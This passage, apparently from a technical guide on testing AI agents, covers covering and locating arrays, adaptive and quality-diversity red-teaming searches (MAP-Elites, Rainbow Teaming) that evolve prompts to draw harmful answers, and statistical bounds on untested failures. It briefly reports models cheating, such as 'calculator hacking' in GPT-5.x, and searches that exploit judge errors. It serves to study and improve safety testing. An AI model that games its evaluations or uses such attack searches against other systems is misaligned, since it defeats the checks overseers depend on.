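### Finding which levels caused a failure

After a failure, the tester can change one factor at a time and see whether the failure disappears. In the bank agent's array, test 4 fails with Bob authorised, the account in memory and no human review. The agent passes if Bob's authorisation is removed or if the account is removed from memory, but it still fails if human review is added. These three further tests show that the cause is the combination of Bob's authorisation and the account in memory.

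For the twelve UK factors, this takes 12 further tests, or 240 runs if the tester repeats each one 20 times. Changing the date to one other month shows whether the date matters, but not which of the other months also fail. Trying every alternative level of every factor takes 41 tests.

Changing a failing row one level at a time doesn't reveal the cause if the row contains two dangerous pairs with no factor in common. Each change leaves at least one pair in place, so the row keeps failing and no factor seems to matter. The tester can then start from a configuration that passes and switch its levels to those of the failing row, one by one. The level that triggers the failure must be part of a cause.

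A covering array often can't identify the cause of a failure, so a tester who has to plan every test in advance needs a different kind of array. *Faster Location in Combinatorial Interaction Testing* gives a covering array with 15 two-level factors and seven tests that covers all 420 pairs of levels, 165 of which appear in only one test. If only one test fails, an average of about 24 pairs explain the failure equally well.

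In a *locating array*, no two combinations appear in exactly the same set of tests, so if only one combination causes failures, the pattern of failed tests identifies it. For pairs among four two-level factors, the paper gives a locating array with seven tests, two more than the smallest covering array. It also describes arrays in which the sets for any two combinations differ by several tests, so that one unreliable result does not point to the wrong cause.

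A *detecting array* simplifies the analysis because every harmless combination appears in at least one test that does not contain the cause. The tester can cross out every combination that appears in a passing test, and whatever remains is the cause.

These are the numbers of tests needed to find one dangerous pair among the UK factors:

| Method | Tests |
|---|---|
| Covering array, then change each factor once | 64 + 12 = 76 |
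| Covering array, then try every alternative level | 64 + 41 = 105 |
| Locating array | at least 96 |
| Detecting array | at least 128 |

The last two figures follow from the three eight-level factors, which have 192 pairs of levels between them. Each test covers three of these pairs. In a locating array, at most one pair per test can appear in that test alone, and every other pair must appear in at least two tests, so the array needs at least 96 tests. In a detecting array, every pair must appear in at least two tests, so the 64 pairs of any two eight-level factors need at least 128 tests. The 512-row array for triples is always large enough to serve as a detecting array for one pair.

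Locating arrays are also hard to compute. With 20 three-level factors there are 1,710 pairs of levels, and checking that no two pairs appear in exactly the same set of tests takes about 1.5 million comparisons. Allowing for two causes at once raises this to more than a trillion. For most testers, following up failures one at a time takes less work.

### How adaptive search goes wrong

A poor failure model can misdirect the search. For example, an additive model cannot guide the search if an agent fails only when its instructions and memory conflict. Kossen and colleagues also warn against using the model under test to predict its own errors, since its predictions will always match its answers. They recommend using a different type of model.

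The tester can detect a poor model by setting aside some tests for random configurations and comparing the results with its predictions. If the model predicts a 2% failure rate for 100 random configurations and 12 of them fail, the tester should stop trusting its scores. Random tests also help when a configuration passes once by luck, since the search may then lower its score and never return to it.

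A search can also get stuck in one region. On the open model GPT-OSS-120B, STELLAR found an average of 155 failures and random testing found 21. But in equal-sized samples, STELLAR's failures covered only 25% of the groups of similar failures, while those from random testing covered 54%. The greedy variant covered 42% but found only 39 failures. Restarting the search from different random configurations is another way to reduce the problem.

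The most misleading results come from a search that exploits the judge's mistakes. Suppose an agent never fails, but the judge wrongly flags 30% of its replies to requests written in slang and none of the others. If a third of random tests use slang, the judge flags 10% of all random tests. An adaptive search will soon use slang in almost every test, and the judge will flag about 30% of them. The search will seem about three times as effective as random testing, though neither method has found a real failure.

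STELLAR's results on harmful questions are open to this objection. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini both guided the search and gave the final verdicts. Its F1 score on 1,000 labelled examples was 0.79, where 1 is perfect. F1 combines the share of flagged cases that are real failures with the share of real failures that are flagged. Some of STELLAR's lead could therefore come from responses that the judge misclassified. The navigation results are less open to the objection, because part of the score comes from comparing the recommended venue with the request.

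The tester should use a different judge for the final verdicts and have people review equal-sized samples of the failures from each method. Multiplying each method's failure count by the share that reviewers confirm gives a fairer comparison. The tester should then measure how often the confirmed failures occur in fresh runs, to avoid circular analysis.

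## Searching a grid of attributes for diverse failures

An adaptive search tends to return many versions of the same failure. *Quality-diversity search* instead keeps the strongest example of each kind. The tester chooses a few attributes, such as the type of harm and the style of the request, and each combination of their values becomes a cell in a grid called an *archive*. A new test replaces the one in its cell only if it causes a worse failure, so a mild failure stays in the archive unless the search finds a worse one of the same kind.

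### How MAP-Elites works

Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, describe the standard algorithm, MAP-Elites. One of their examples is a search for the fastest robot of every height and weight. Applied to testing, the steps are:

1. Choose the attributes that form the grid and divide each into levels.
2. Generate some random tests, score them and put each in its cell.
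3. Pick a filled cell at random and copy the test it holds.
4. Change the copy.
5. Run and score the changed test, and work out which cell it belongs to.
6. Store the test if that cell is empty or holds a test with a lower score. Otherwise discard it.
7. Go back to step 3 until the budget runs out.

Suppose a tester looks for harmful answers in three risk categories and three styles of request. A judge scores each answer from 0 (harmless) to 1 (clearly harmful). Random tests have filled three of the nine cells: a direct request about fraud (0.1), a role-play request about private information (0.4) and a request for medical advice in slang (0.2). The next three iterations might go as follows:

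- The search picks the privacy request and changes its subject to fraud. The result scores 0.6, and the search stores it because the cell for fraud by role play is empty.
- The search picks this new request and removes the role play. The result scores 0.3 and replaces the direct fraud request that scored 0.1.
- The search picks the direct fraud request and turns it into a request for medical advice in slang. The result scores 0.1, and the search discards it because the cell already holds a 0.2.

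| | Direct | Role play | Slang |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 0.3 | 0.6 | empty |
| Privacy | empty | 0.4 | empty |
| Medical advice | empty | empty | 0.2 |

The better direct fraud request descended from a privacy request. Mouret and Clune similarly traced the ancestry of stored solutions in an experiment with small neural networks and found that lines of descent often crossed distant parts of the grid. In that experiment, which they call preliminary, MAP-Elites also found a better single solution than a search that looked only for the best one.

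### What the measures hide

*Coverage* is the share of cells that hold a test, and the *QD-Score* is the sum of the stored scores. In the example, the three iterations raise coverage from 33% to 44% and the QD-Score from 0.7 to 1.5.

Coverage does not show whether the stored tests are failures. *Manifold of Failure* (2026) reports 72.32% coverage for GPT-5-Mini, the highest of three models, although no stored test drew a harmful answer from it. Llama-3-8B had lower coverage, 63.04%, but 370 cells with failures. If the grid has 625 cells, which fits these percentages, then 370 of Llama's 394 filled cells hold failures.

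The QD-Score is a total and does not show how the scores are spread across cells. A QD-Score of 1.5 could come from two cells at 0.75 or from five at 0.3. An *archive profile* distinguishes these cases by giving the share of cells that reach each possible score. *Benchmarking Quality-Diversity Algorithms on Neuroevolution for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) shows that the area under the profile is proportional to the QD-Score, so archives with the same total can have different profiles. In the example, one cell in nine reaches 0.5 and none reaches 0.7.

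Neither measure detects when tests in different cells are nearly identical, so some researchers also measure how many word sequences the stored prompts share. Another option is the Vendi Score, which *Quality-Diversity Optimization as Multi-Objective Optimization* (2026) reports alongside coverage. It estimates the effective number of different items from their similarity to one another, so it needs no cells. But it does not show which kinds of failure are missing, and it depends on how the researcher measures similarity.

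Random variation inflates the scores, because each cell keeps its best result. Suppose every request fails 5% of the time and the search tries 50 requests in each cell. About 92% of cells will then store an apparent failure, but only 5% of the stored requests will fail on the next run. *Don't Bet on Luck Alone* (2023) corrects the QD-Score by using each stored solution's expected score instead of its score from a single run. For a language model, this means running the stored requests again.

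### Rainbow Teaming

*Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) applied quality-diversity search to the safety testing of language models. Its grid crossed ten risk categories with ten styles of request. One language model rewrote stored prompts, the target model answered the rewritten prompts, and a third model judged the answers.

Samvelyan and colleagues changed MAP-Elites in two main ways. The search chose the destination cell before rewriting the prompt, and favoured cells with low scores. The judge compared the new answer with the answer to the stored prompt instead of giving each a score. They argue that when a judge gives scores, the search can exploit its mistakes and cannot improve on a prompt that already has the top score.

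After 2,000 iterations, GPT-4 classed about 92% of the stored prompts as successful against Llama 2-chat 7B and Llama 3-Instruct 8B, and 98% against Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B. These are shares of cells for which the search found a working prompt, not shares of harmful requests that the models answer. On Llama 2-chat 7B, the full method did better than a search that wrote every prompt from scratch and one that reworked prompts only within their own cells.

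The search discarded rewrites that were too similar to the prompt they came from. Without this filter, the success rate rose to 99%, but a measure of overlap between the stored prompts almost doubled, from 0.42 to 0.79. Because the categories overlap, the search could reuse effective prompts in several cells, and it did. A full archive can therefore contain far fewer distinct failures than cells.

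An archive of prompts built for one model may work poorly on another. Prompts found against Llama 3 worked on Mistral 82% of the time, but prompts found against Mistral worked on Llama 3 only 10% of the time. In a separate experiment on cybersecurity, the automatic judge accepted every prompt in the archives for four models, while human experts accepted 80% to 94%.

Samvelyan and colleagues then trained Llama 2-chat 7B to refuse the prompts from 12 archives and tested it on the 300 prompts in three others. The success rate of those 300 prompts fell from 92% to 0.3%. When the researchers ran a new search against the retrained model, however, 39% of the prompts it found succeeded, a weakness that rerunning the old prompts would have almost entirely missed.

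### Training models to fill the grid

*Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (Wang, Xue and colleagues, 2025) trains language models to write the prompts. Its grid has 154 cells, one for each combination of 14 risk categories and 11 styles. Four attacker models, all based on GPT-2, each specialise in some of the styles. An attacker earns a high reward only if its prompt draws a harmful answer and fits the requested category and style.

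The researchers compared their method with Rainbow Teaming, with an extension of it called Ruby Teaming, and with two ways of training a single attacker. REINFORCE rewards harmful answers, while GFlowNets also encourage variety by generating prompts in proportion to their reward. The table gives the average QD-Score, out of a possible 154, and the coverage:

| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-7B |
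|---|---|---|---|
| Rainbow Teaming | 32.1 (40%) | 53.2 (66%) | 60.0 (46%) |
| Ruby Teaming | 45.5 (58%) | 74.8 (82%) | 64.6 (54%) |
| REINFORCE | 64.2 (58%) | 63.9 (58%) | 81.2 (68%) |
| GFlowNets | 80.2 (74%) | 77.0 (75%) | 101.3 (80%) |
| Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming | 102.2 (96%) | 93.9 (98%) | 130.2 (98%) |

The new method leads GFlowNets mostly because it fills more cells. Dividing each total by the number of filled cells gives an average score of about 0.7 for both methods on Llama. On Gemma the new method's average is slightly lower, at 0.62 compared with 0.67, and on Qwen it is slightly higher.

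The comparison with Rainbow and Ruby Teaming is uneven. Both methods started from prompts in public datasets, which filled only 11% to 13% of the cells, while the trained attackers learned from an improved set that already filled 32% to 37%.

Another model, Llama Guard 3, supplied both the reward during training and the harm scores in the table, so the attackers may have learned to exploit its mistakes. Wang and colleagues had an independent model relabel the styles, and their method still led, with 96.2 against 71.7 for GFlowNets on Llama. This supports the claim of variety, but it doesn't check whether the answers were really harmful, because the researchers left the harm scores unchanged.

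### Evolving strategies instead of sentences

*Quality-Diversity Evolution for Discovering Diverse Vulnerabilities in LLM Safety* (Mitra, 2026) searches over descriptions of strategies, and a program turns each description into a prompt. The grid has 216 cells, which combine six strategies, six ways of encoding the text and six ranges of prompt length. The targets were GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Devstral-small-2, an open coding model without dedicated safety training. The budget was about 900 prompts per model (30 candidates in each of 30 generations), or 600 for Devstral.

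The search filled 36 of 216 cells (16.7%), and coverage stopped rising at around generation 20. Mitra takes this plateau as a sign that the budget was large enough. But a search can also stop finding new cells because its ways of changing a test are too limited. Some of the 180 empty cells may be impossible to fill, since the length of a prompt depends partly on its strategy and encoding.

This problem may not need an evolutionary search. Mouret and Clune point out that MAP-Elites is unnecessary when the tester can move directly to any cell. Here the tester can set the strategy and encoding directly, and 900 prompts would be enough to test each of the 36 pairs 25 times. Mitra did not compare the search with this baseline or any other.

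The judge looked for common refusal phrases. In a sample of 50 answers, it misclassified about 12%, mainly by counting ambiguous answers as refusals. Every prompt contained the same placeholder instead of a specific harmful request, so a compliant answer was not necessarily dangerous.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet never scored above 0.4, the score for an ambiguous answer, under any strategy. The scores were nearly uniform and gave the search little guidance, so Mitra does not conclude that a larger search would fail.

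### Searching without a fixed grid

A fixed grid cannot record differences that the tester did not choose as attributes. *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models* (Shelar and Desell, 2026) groups prompts by similarity instead. These groups, called species, form and merge during the search. The search usually picks the parents of a new prompt from the same species.

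The researchers compared two measures of similarity. One compares the prompts' embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent their meaning. The other uses a language model to estimate whether two prompts imply each other. The researchers combined each measure with two rules for grouping prompts into species. Under the *leader* rule, a prompt joins a species if it is close to that species' highest-scoring member. Under the *chain* rule, two prompts can belong to the same species if a series of similar neighbours connects them, even if the two have little in common.

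They ran each of the four combinations, and a search without species, ten times with 2,000 tests per run. All runs began with the same 50 prompts and targeted Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct. An OpenAI moderation model scored the answers from 0 to 1. For each run, the researchers averaged the 50 highest scores:

| Similarity measure | Grouping rule | Median top-50 score | Median number of species |
|---|---|---|---|
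| Embedding | Leader | 0.69 | 89 |
| Embedding | Chain | 0.80 | 55 |
| Implication | Leader | 0.63 | 60.5 |
| Implication | Chain | 0.80 | 2 |
| None | None | 0.60 | none |

The chain rule had higher medians, but ten runs were too few to establish an advantage. The estimated difference in average score was 0.05 with embeddings (95% interval −0.11 to 0.22) and 0.16 with implication (−0.004 to 0.32). The top prompts became more alike over time in every version.

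The number of species was a poor guide to both scores and variety. The search with a median of two species matched the highest score, although one species typically held over 99% of its grouped prompts. That search's highest-scoring ungrouped prompts covered only seven topics, and almost half of them descended from a single starting topic. With embeddings and the chain rule, the 21 highest-scoring species covered 20 topics.

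Without a grid, the tester therefore still chooses which attributes matter, but does so by choosing a similarity measure. The tester also has no list of empty cells. *Dominated Novelty Search* (2025) deals with this by placing the results of grid-free methods on a common grid afterwards to compare their coverage.

### Archives and covering arrays

An archive is practical only for a few attributes, because the number of cells multiplies with each one. This table assumes ten levels per attribute and a budget of 2,000 tests:

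| Attributes | Cells | Tests per cell | Tests needed to cover every pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 20 | 100 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 2 | 100 |
| 6 | 1,000,000 | 0.002 | 100 to 180 |

With six attributes, the search could fill at most 0.2% of the archive. A covering array for the same six attributes needs at most 180 tests, since six columns of the array for 20 ten-level inputs already cover every pair of values. But it may test each pair only once, in a single rendering that happens to pass. An archive with two attributes tries many renderings in each cell and keeps the one that causes the worst behaviour.

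For the UK institute's factors, an archive built on reasoning privacy and anti-misalignment instructions would have 8 · 5 = 40 cells. A budget of 2,500 tests allows about 62 attempts per cell. The search can still vary the other ten factors, but it isn't guaranteed to try all their levels. If removing human review makes failures more likely, most stored tests may lack human review, and the archive will then contain little evidence about agents that work under it.

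The tester can run the 64-row pairwise array first and use its results to choose the archive's attributes. The 64 tests then become the archive's first entries, so the search begins with every pair of levels represented. The tester can use the other 2,436 tests to look for worse behaviour in each cell.

### What an empty cell means

In the original MAP-Elites, a cell is empty only if the search never produced a test with those attributes. Some safety testers store only failures, so a cell in their archive may be empty even though many tests with those attributes were run and passed. A tester has to know which rule the archive follows to interpret an empty cell.

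An empty cell does not show that the system is safe there. Mouret and Clune explain that a cell can be empty because no possible solution has those attributes or because the search failed to find one. If the archive stores only failures, a cell may also be empty because the judge passed a harmful answer.

A tester can check whether a cell is possible by asking someone to write a test for it. Mouret and Clune instead leave out cells that no run of any method has filled. This avoids penalising a search for failing to fill impossible cells, but it also leaves out possible cells that every search missed.

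Donaghy and Rastogi (2026), in *DEI*, provide evidence that empty cells can result from the search itself. They used language models to write programs for Core War, a game in which programs try to disable one another. One model working alone filled 63.0% of the grid, and four copies of the same model filled 59.0%. Four different models filled 80.6% with the same total number of calls. Nearly half of the cells that the single model left empty could therefore be filled. The game is unrelated to safety, but a language model that rewrites test prompts could have similar blind spots.

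A longer search, or a second one with a different model rewriting the prompts, can show whether the first was incomplete. Suppose one search finds failures in 60 cells and another finds them in 50, with 40 cells in common, so that together they have found 70. The second search found two thirds of the first's cells. If the searches are independent, it should also have found about two thirds of all the cells with failures, which puts the total at about 75, including five that neither search found. The true number is probably higher, because cells that are hard for one search tend to be hard for the other.

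*Seeded failures* offer a more direct check. The tester modifies a copy of the system so that it fails under known conditions in, say, 20 cells, then runs the search without giving it the list of those cells. If the search finds 15 of the 20, it misses about a quarter of failures like these. Even if it finds all 20, its true miss rate could be as high as 14% (at 95% confidence).

The record of the run shows why each of the five failures was missed. The judge is at fault if a test triggered the failure and the judge passed the answer. If no test triggered it, the search is at fault, provided that someone can write a test that triggers it.

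Seeded failures, like the known failures used to check a judge, should resemble the real failures that worry the tester, including in how hard they are to trigger.

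## What a passed test suite shows about untested combinations

A test suite can pass in full with almost every combination untested. The 64-row array for the UK institute's twelve factors leaves out 7,372,736 of the 7,372,800 configurations. A tester can draw conclusions about the untested configurations by deducing them from what the array contains, by using statistics from random tests, or by fitting a model that assumes behaviour has a simple structure. These methods support different claims and rest on different assumptions.

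### Deduction from a covering array

If every test in an array of strength t passes, this rules out all failures caused by t or fewer levels, because each such combination appears in at least one test. For the twelve factors, 64 passing tests rule out failures caused by one or two levels in all 7,372,800 configurations, and 512 also rule out those caused by three.

This reasoning holds only if the factor model is complete, the system behaves the same way every time, and the oracle is right. Small changes to the bank agent make each of these conditions false.

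Suppose the agent checks authorisation for requests made through the bank's website but not through its mobile app, so an unauthorised app user can move money. The failure needs only two conditions, an unauthorised user and the mobile app, but a tester who sends every request through the website never creates the second. Increasing the array's strength doesn't help, because the array has no column for how the request arrives.

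If the agent makes its mistake in only 30% of runs that combine Bob and the new account, and one row contains that pair, a single run of that row passes 70% of the time. If every row passes 59 runs, the tester can make a weaker claim with 95% confidence, that no row fails in 5% of runs or more. The claim covers all 64 rows together without a stricter limit for each, because if even one row failed that often, it would have at most a 5% chance of passing all its runs, and the whole suite could not have a higher chance than that.

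Finally, suppose the oracle searches the transaction log for payments by Bob as soon as the agent finishes. If the agent schedules a payment for the next morning, the log is still empty and the test wrongly passes, however many times it is repeated.

Even when all three premises hold, the conclusion covers only failures caused by interactions among t or fewer factors. The agent-update study found 18 failures with three updates in agents that had passed with every pair of updates.

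### The 3/n bound from random tests

If a tester draws n uses independently from the situations the system will face and all of them pass, the calculation for repeated runs of one configuration also gives an upper bound on the failure rate across all uses. With 95% confidence, that rate is below 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n, which is 0.12% after 2,500 passes. One failure among the n tests raises the bound to about 4.7/n.

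The formula doesn't include the number of possible combinations. The tester also doesn't need a list of factors, because conditions nobody thought of, such as the mobile app, appear in the sample as often as they do in use.

The bound applies only to the mix of situations the tester sampled. GPT-5 never misbehaved in 10 of the 11 environments that Järviniemi and colleagues built. If it had the average of about 2,500 runs in each, its misbehaviour rate in each of those 10 is probably below 0.12%. But that rate is for the institute's mix of tests, 75% of which include a goal conflict, and nobody knows how common such conflicts are in real offices.

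Tests chosen for their severity don't support the bound either. Of the questions that Qwen2.5-VL answered correctly at every maximum intensity in M3-Test, it got 14% wrong under some other combination.

### Why the bound says little about a rare combination

Suppose Bob and the new account occur together in one use out of 10,000, and the agent fails every time they do. The chance that 2,500 random uses include no such case is 0.9999²⁵⁰⁰, or 78%, so the tester will probably see only passes and report a failure rate below 0.12%. The report is correct, since the true rate is 0.01%, but it doesn't help the owner of the account.

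If a combination makes up a share q of uses and fails at rate r, it contributes q · r to the overall failure rate, so r can be at most 3/(nq). With n = 2,500 and q = 0.0001, this limit is 12, or 1,200%, which rules out nothing. To show that the agent fails in less than 5% of such cases, the tester needs 59 of them, which would take about 590,000 random uses to collect. Creating the combination deliberately, as a covering array does, takes far fewer runs.

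The bound also fails when use changes. If the bank starts encouraging customers to share accounts, Bob's case might go from one use in 10,000 to one in ten, and the failure rate would rise from 0.01% to 10%. If no situation becomes more than B times as common as it was in the tests, the new failure rate is at most B times the old one, so the bound becomes 3B/n. With 2,500 passes and B = 10, that is 1.2%. In Bob's case B is 1,000, which gives a bound of 120% and so rules out no failure rate.

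An attacker who learns about Bob's case can send the same request every time, so the relevant failure rate is the one for the worst situation the attacker can find. The average failure rate over ordinary use does not limit that rate.

### How closely tests can match real use

OpenAI has tried to make its tests resemble a random sample of deployment situations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) take real ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a randomly chosen user message, and have the new model write the next reply. Graders based on GPT-5 then look for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The researchers put the lowest detectable rate for a new kind of misbehaviour at about 0.003%, which is the 3/n bound for 100,000 passed tests.

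Forecasts of how often each kind of misbehavior would occur after release were generally within a factor of two to five of the measured rates. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was on "calculator hacking", a kind of cheating that had first appeared in GPT-5.1. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher.

Williams and colleagues found that most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulated environment and the real one, such as tools that responded differently. Changes in what users asked seem to have played little part. The researchers separated the two sources by having GPT-5.4 also answer conversations from its own deployment. Without the environmental differences, their worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. A tester can therefore sample the right conversations and still get a badly wrong rate if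 the simulated environment is unrealistic.

The sample also left out business accounts, conversations with attached files, and use through other companies' software. A low failure rate in the sampled conversations is not evidence about those uses.

### Predicting untested combinations from a simple structure

A fitted model can make a separate prediction for each configuration, which the 3/n bound can't. But it relies on the assumption that behaviour depends on only a few interactions, or only on interactions between a few factors.

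When each factor has two levels, we can write them as +1 and −1. For a configuration with failure rate p, we define f as 1 − 2p, so f is +1 if the system always passes and −1 if it always fails. We can write f as a sum of terms, each a coefficient times the product of zero or more different factors. The *degree* of f is the largest number of factors in any term with a nonzero coefficient.

If B is +1 when Bob is authorised and A is +1 when the account is in memory, the bank agent's behaviour is

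f = ½ − ½B − ½A − ½BA.

This gives −1 when both are present and +1 otherwise. The function has degree two, and these four coefficients determine the result in every configuration, however many harmless factors the tester adds.

The tester can estimate a coefficient from random tests. For the last term, they score each pass as +1 and each failure as −1, multiply each score by A and B, and average over all tests. Twelve factors have 79 coefficients of degree two or less. With 2,500 random tests, each estimate has a standard error of at most 0.02, so coefficients of ½ are easy to distinguish from zero.

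The older method for learning such functions needs a number of tests that grows roughly as nᵈ, where n is now the number of factors and d is the degree. Eskenazis and Ivanisvili (2021), in *Learning low-degree functions from a logarithmic number of random queries*, improved on this by setting all small estimated coefficients to zero. They proved that the number of tests

N ≥ min{exp(C · d^(3/2) · √(log d)) / εᵈ⁺¹, 4dnᵈ/ε} · log(n/δ)

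is enough to keep the average squared error in f below ε with probability 1 − δ, where C is a large constant. For a fixed degree and accuracy, N eventually grows only with log n. If δ is 5%, going from 1,000 factors to 2,000 then adds about 7% to the number of tests, whereas the older method needs more than four times as many when the degree is two.

This is of little use to a tester with twelve factors. With d = 2, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives about 631,000 tests, although twelve two-level factors have only 4,096 configurations. The number is so large because it must be enough for the hardest functions of degree two, and the bank agent's function is much easier. The practical lesson is that prediction need not take many tests, even with many factors, if few of them interact at a time.

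The guarantee also concerns average error. An ε of 0.01 corresponds to a typical error of 5 percentage points in the failure rate. But if ten of the 4,096 configurations always fail and the model predicts that they pass, the average squared error could still be only 10 · 4/4,096 = 0.0098, even though a safety tester may care most about those ten.

Most of the UK factors have more than two levels. *Quantum and classical low-degree learning via a dimension-free Remez inequality* (2023) extends the learning results to such factors, provided they all have the same number of levels. Neither result applies directly to the institute's additive logistic model, because effects that add up in log-odds usually involve interactions of many orders when converted to failure rates.

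### Checking the assumption on held-out tests

A model that fits its own data well may still be wrong about new combinations. To check, the tester sets aside random configurations before fitting, predicts their failure rates, and then runs each one enough times to compare the predicted and observed rates. If all 300 predictions are right, then by the 3/n bound the model is wrong about fewer than 1% of configurations, with 95% confidence. The tester no longer has to assume the simple structure, but 1% of the UK model's configurations is still more than 73,000.

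Random configurations are a weak check on particular interactions. Each triple of levels from the three eight-level factors appears in one configuration out of 512, so 300 held-out tests have only a 44% chance of including a given triple. A stricter check is to remove every run that contains a chosen combination, such as a goal conflict without oversight, fit the model to the remaining runs, and predict the removed ones. Large errors show that the model can't predict that combination from its parts.

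Evidence so far suggests that simple models don't explain AI behaviour well, since even the institute's fuller additive model accounted for only about half of the explainable variation.

### Robots that had seen the pairs but not the triples

*Compositional generalisation* is the ability of a system that has learned some combinations of familiar parts to handle new combinations of them. In *Diagnosing Compositional Generalization in Sequential Robot Tasks*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot arm to put one of four objects into one of four containers and then press one of four buttons. They trained it on some of the 64 possible tasks and tested it on the others, always including every object, container and button in training.

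Each unseen task combines an object, a container and a button, which form three pairs. For a given number of training tasks, the robot generally succeeded more often on unseen tasks when more of their pairs had occurred in training. The effect was strongest when the robot had trained on 12 tasks or fewer.

The researchers then chose 16 training tasks that contained every pair exactly once, as in an orthogonal array. The robot succeeded in 78.2% of attempts at the other 48 tasks. A robot trained on all 64 succeeded in 78.6%. Both robots trained on the same total number of demonstrations, so the second saw fewer of each task, which may have held it back. Its disadvantage with small and medium numbers of demonstrations narrowed as the researchers added more.

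Covering pairs worked here because the three parts of the task hardly affect one another. In a harder task, the robot had to put two objects into different containers. Its instructions named only the second container, so it had to avoid that container when placing the first object. When the robot was trained on fewer pairs of first object and second container, with the number of training tasks fixed, it succeeded less often on unseen tasks and more often put both objects into the same container. Variety in the other pairs did not make up for the missing ones.

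The results are encouraging, but they come from a few simple tasks, and even 78.2% is far below what a safety tester would want. In a further experiment with human demonstrations, the robot succeeded in 12.96% of attempts at unseen tasks and 11.67% of attempts at tasks it had trained on. The similarity between these figures means little because the robot failed nearly nine in ten attempts at both.

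### Coverage in training and coverage in testing

Training on every pair changed what the robot could do, but testing a system on every pair does not change the system. The robot study therefore does not justify concluding that an agent that passes 16 tests will probably pass the other 48.

In another experiment, Wang and colleagues trained a robot on only four tasks, with each object, container and button appearing once. The robot did well on those four tasks but succeeded in only 0.4% of attempts at the others. A tester who happened to choose the same four tasks would have thought the robot reliable.

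After further training with one demonstration of each of the 64 tasks, the robot's success rate on the tasks outside the original four rose to 54.7%. The researchers infer that the robot already had most of the necessary skills but could not choose the right ones for an unfamiliar combination. The same could be true of a language model that follows two instructions correctly when they are given separately but mishandles them together.

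A pass on a combination that the system trained on is weak evidence about combinations that were not in its training data. Where possible, a tester should therefore find out which combinations were in that data and include some that were not. Developers often can't supply a full list, and outside testers almost never have one. Passes are also weaker evidence if developers train a model on the tests it failed, because later passes on those tests may show only that it has learned them. In the Rainbow Teaming experiment, a new search still found many prompts that worked on the retrained model.

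### Why passed combinations can't guarantee the rest

In *A Theoretical Analysis of Provable Compositional Generalization in Neural Networks*, Li (2025) argues that correct behaviour on some new combinations never implies correct behaviour on the others. Many functions give the same outputs on any incomplete set of tests, so the results alone can't show which one the system has learned.

One example has three variables, each 0 or 1, and the right answer is 1 when an odd number of them are 1. An ordinary neural network trained on six of the eight possible combinations got all six right and the other two wrong in each of 25 runs. A pairwise array would have exposed this particular failure, because both missing combinations have a 1 in first place and a 0 in third, and none of the six training combinations contains that pair.

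On the same task, however, a pairwise array can miss a faulty system. The inputs 000, 011, 101 and 110 contain every pair of values, and the right answer to all four is 0. A system that always answers 0 passes all four tests and fails on the other four inputs.

Li gives a computer-checked proof of when a guarantee is possible. The network's structure must match the steps of the task, and each intermediate result must keep only the distinctions those steps need. In the example, the network must first combine two inputs into a single 0 or 1, then combine that with the third. Networks built and trained this way answered all eight inputs correctly in every run. But nobody knows the true steps of an open-ended task such as running an office inbox, and Li accepts that meeting the conditions for such tasks is inherently difficult.

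He goes too far in concluding that, without such a proof, there is no principled reason to trust a system on unseen combinations. Random tests of unseen combinations support a bound on the share that fail, whatever the system's structure, though they can't show that the share is zero or which combinations fail.

### Estimating failures that nobody has seen

Testing usually finds some failures, and developers repair them. They can then use the *Good-Turing estimate*, which I. J. Good published in 1953, to predict how often users will meet a kind of failure that testing never revealed. If n random tests reveal f₁ kinds of failure exactly once each, the chance that the next test reveals a new kind is about f₁/n.

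The reason is that a test in the sample shows a kind of failure absent from all the others only if that kind occurred exactly once. The share of such tests is f₁/n. The next test is compared with n tests instead of n − 1, so its chance of showing a new kind of failure is about the same.

Suppose 1,000 random uses of the bank agent include 30 failures. In 18 the agent exceeds a transfer limit, in seven it reveals an address, and the other five are each a different kind of failure. The estimated chance that the next use fails in a new way is 5/1,000 = 0.5%. If the developers repair all seven kinds without creating new ones, they should expect a failure rate of about 0.5%, down from 3%.

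A tester can count combinations of levels in the same way. If 400 of 2,500 recorded uses each have a configuration that appears only once in the records, about 16% of future uses will have a configuration that is not in the records. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends the idea to situations that testers have seen too rarely to rely on, by setting a minimum number of examples for each.

The estimate can be quite inaccurate. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) quotes a guarantee that, with probability 1 − γ, its error is at most

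1/n + 2.42 · √(ln(4/γ)/n).

With 2,500 tests and 95% confidence, the formula guarantees that the error is at most about 10 percentage points. Lowering that limit to one point takes about 257,000 tests. The real error is often smaller, but the formula can't guarantee this without further assumptions.

### Good-Turing estimates in software testing

Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, brought the estimate to *fuzzing*, in which a program bombards software with automatically generated inputs. He treats each path through the software's code as a species and each input as an animal that an ecologist has caught. In one example, a fuzzer tested a library that reads image files:

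| Time | Inputs | Paths seen once | Estimated chance of a new path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 63.6 million | 447 | 7 in a million |
| 24 hours | 124.8 million | 95 | 0.8 in a million |

No input crashed the library. Böhme counts the first crash as a new species, so the Good-Turing estimate also gives an upper bound on the chance that the next input causes a crash. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) recommends using the estimate to measure the risk that remains when testing has found no errors. But for crashes alone, the 3/n bound is much tighter, at about 0.02 in a million after 24 hours. Good-Turing is more useful when the tester has already found failures and wants to know the chance of finding a new kind.

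Both calculations assume that tests are independent, but this fuzzer builds new inputs from earlier ones that reached new code. Böhme found that the estimates still worked reasonably well, though some were far off. After ten minutes, the tests had run 70.5% of the library's statements, and a related formula predicted that this would rise to 71.7% after another five minutes. It rose to 83.3%, because the fuzzer had found a way into a new part of the code. An adaptive search for an AI's failures could make a similar jump just after a tester decides that little remains to be found.

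### Deciding when to stop

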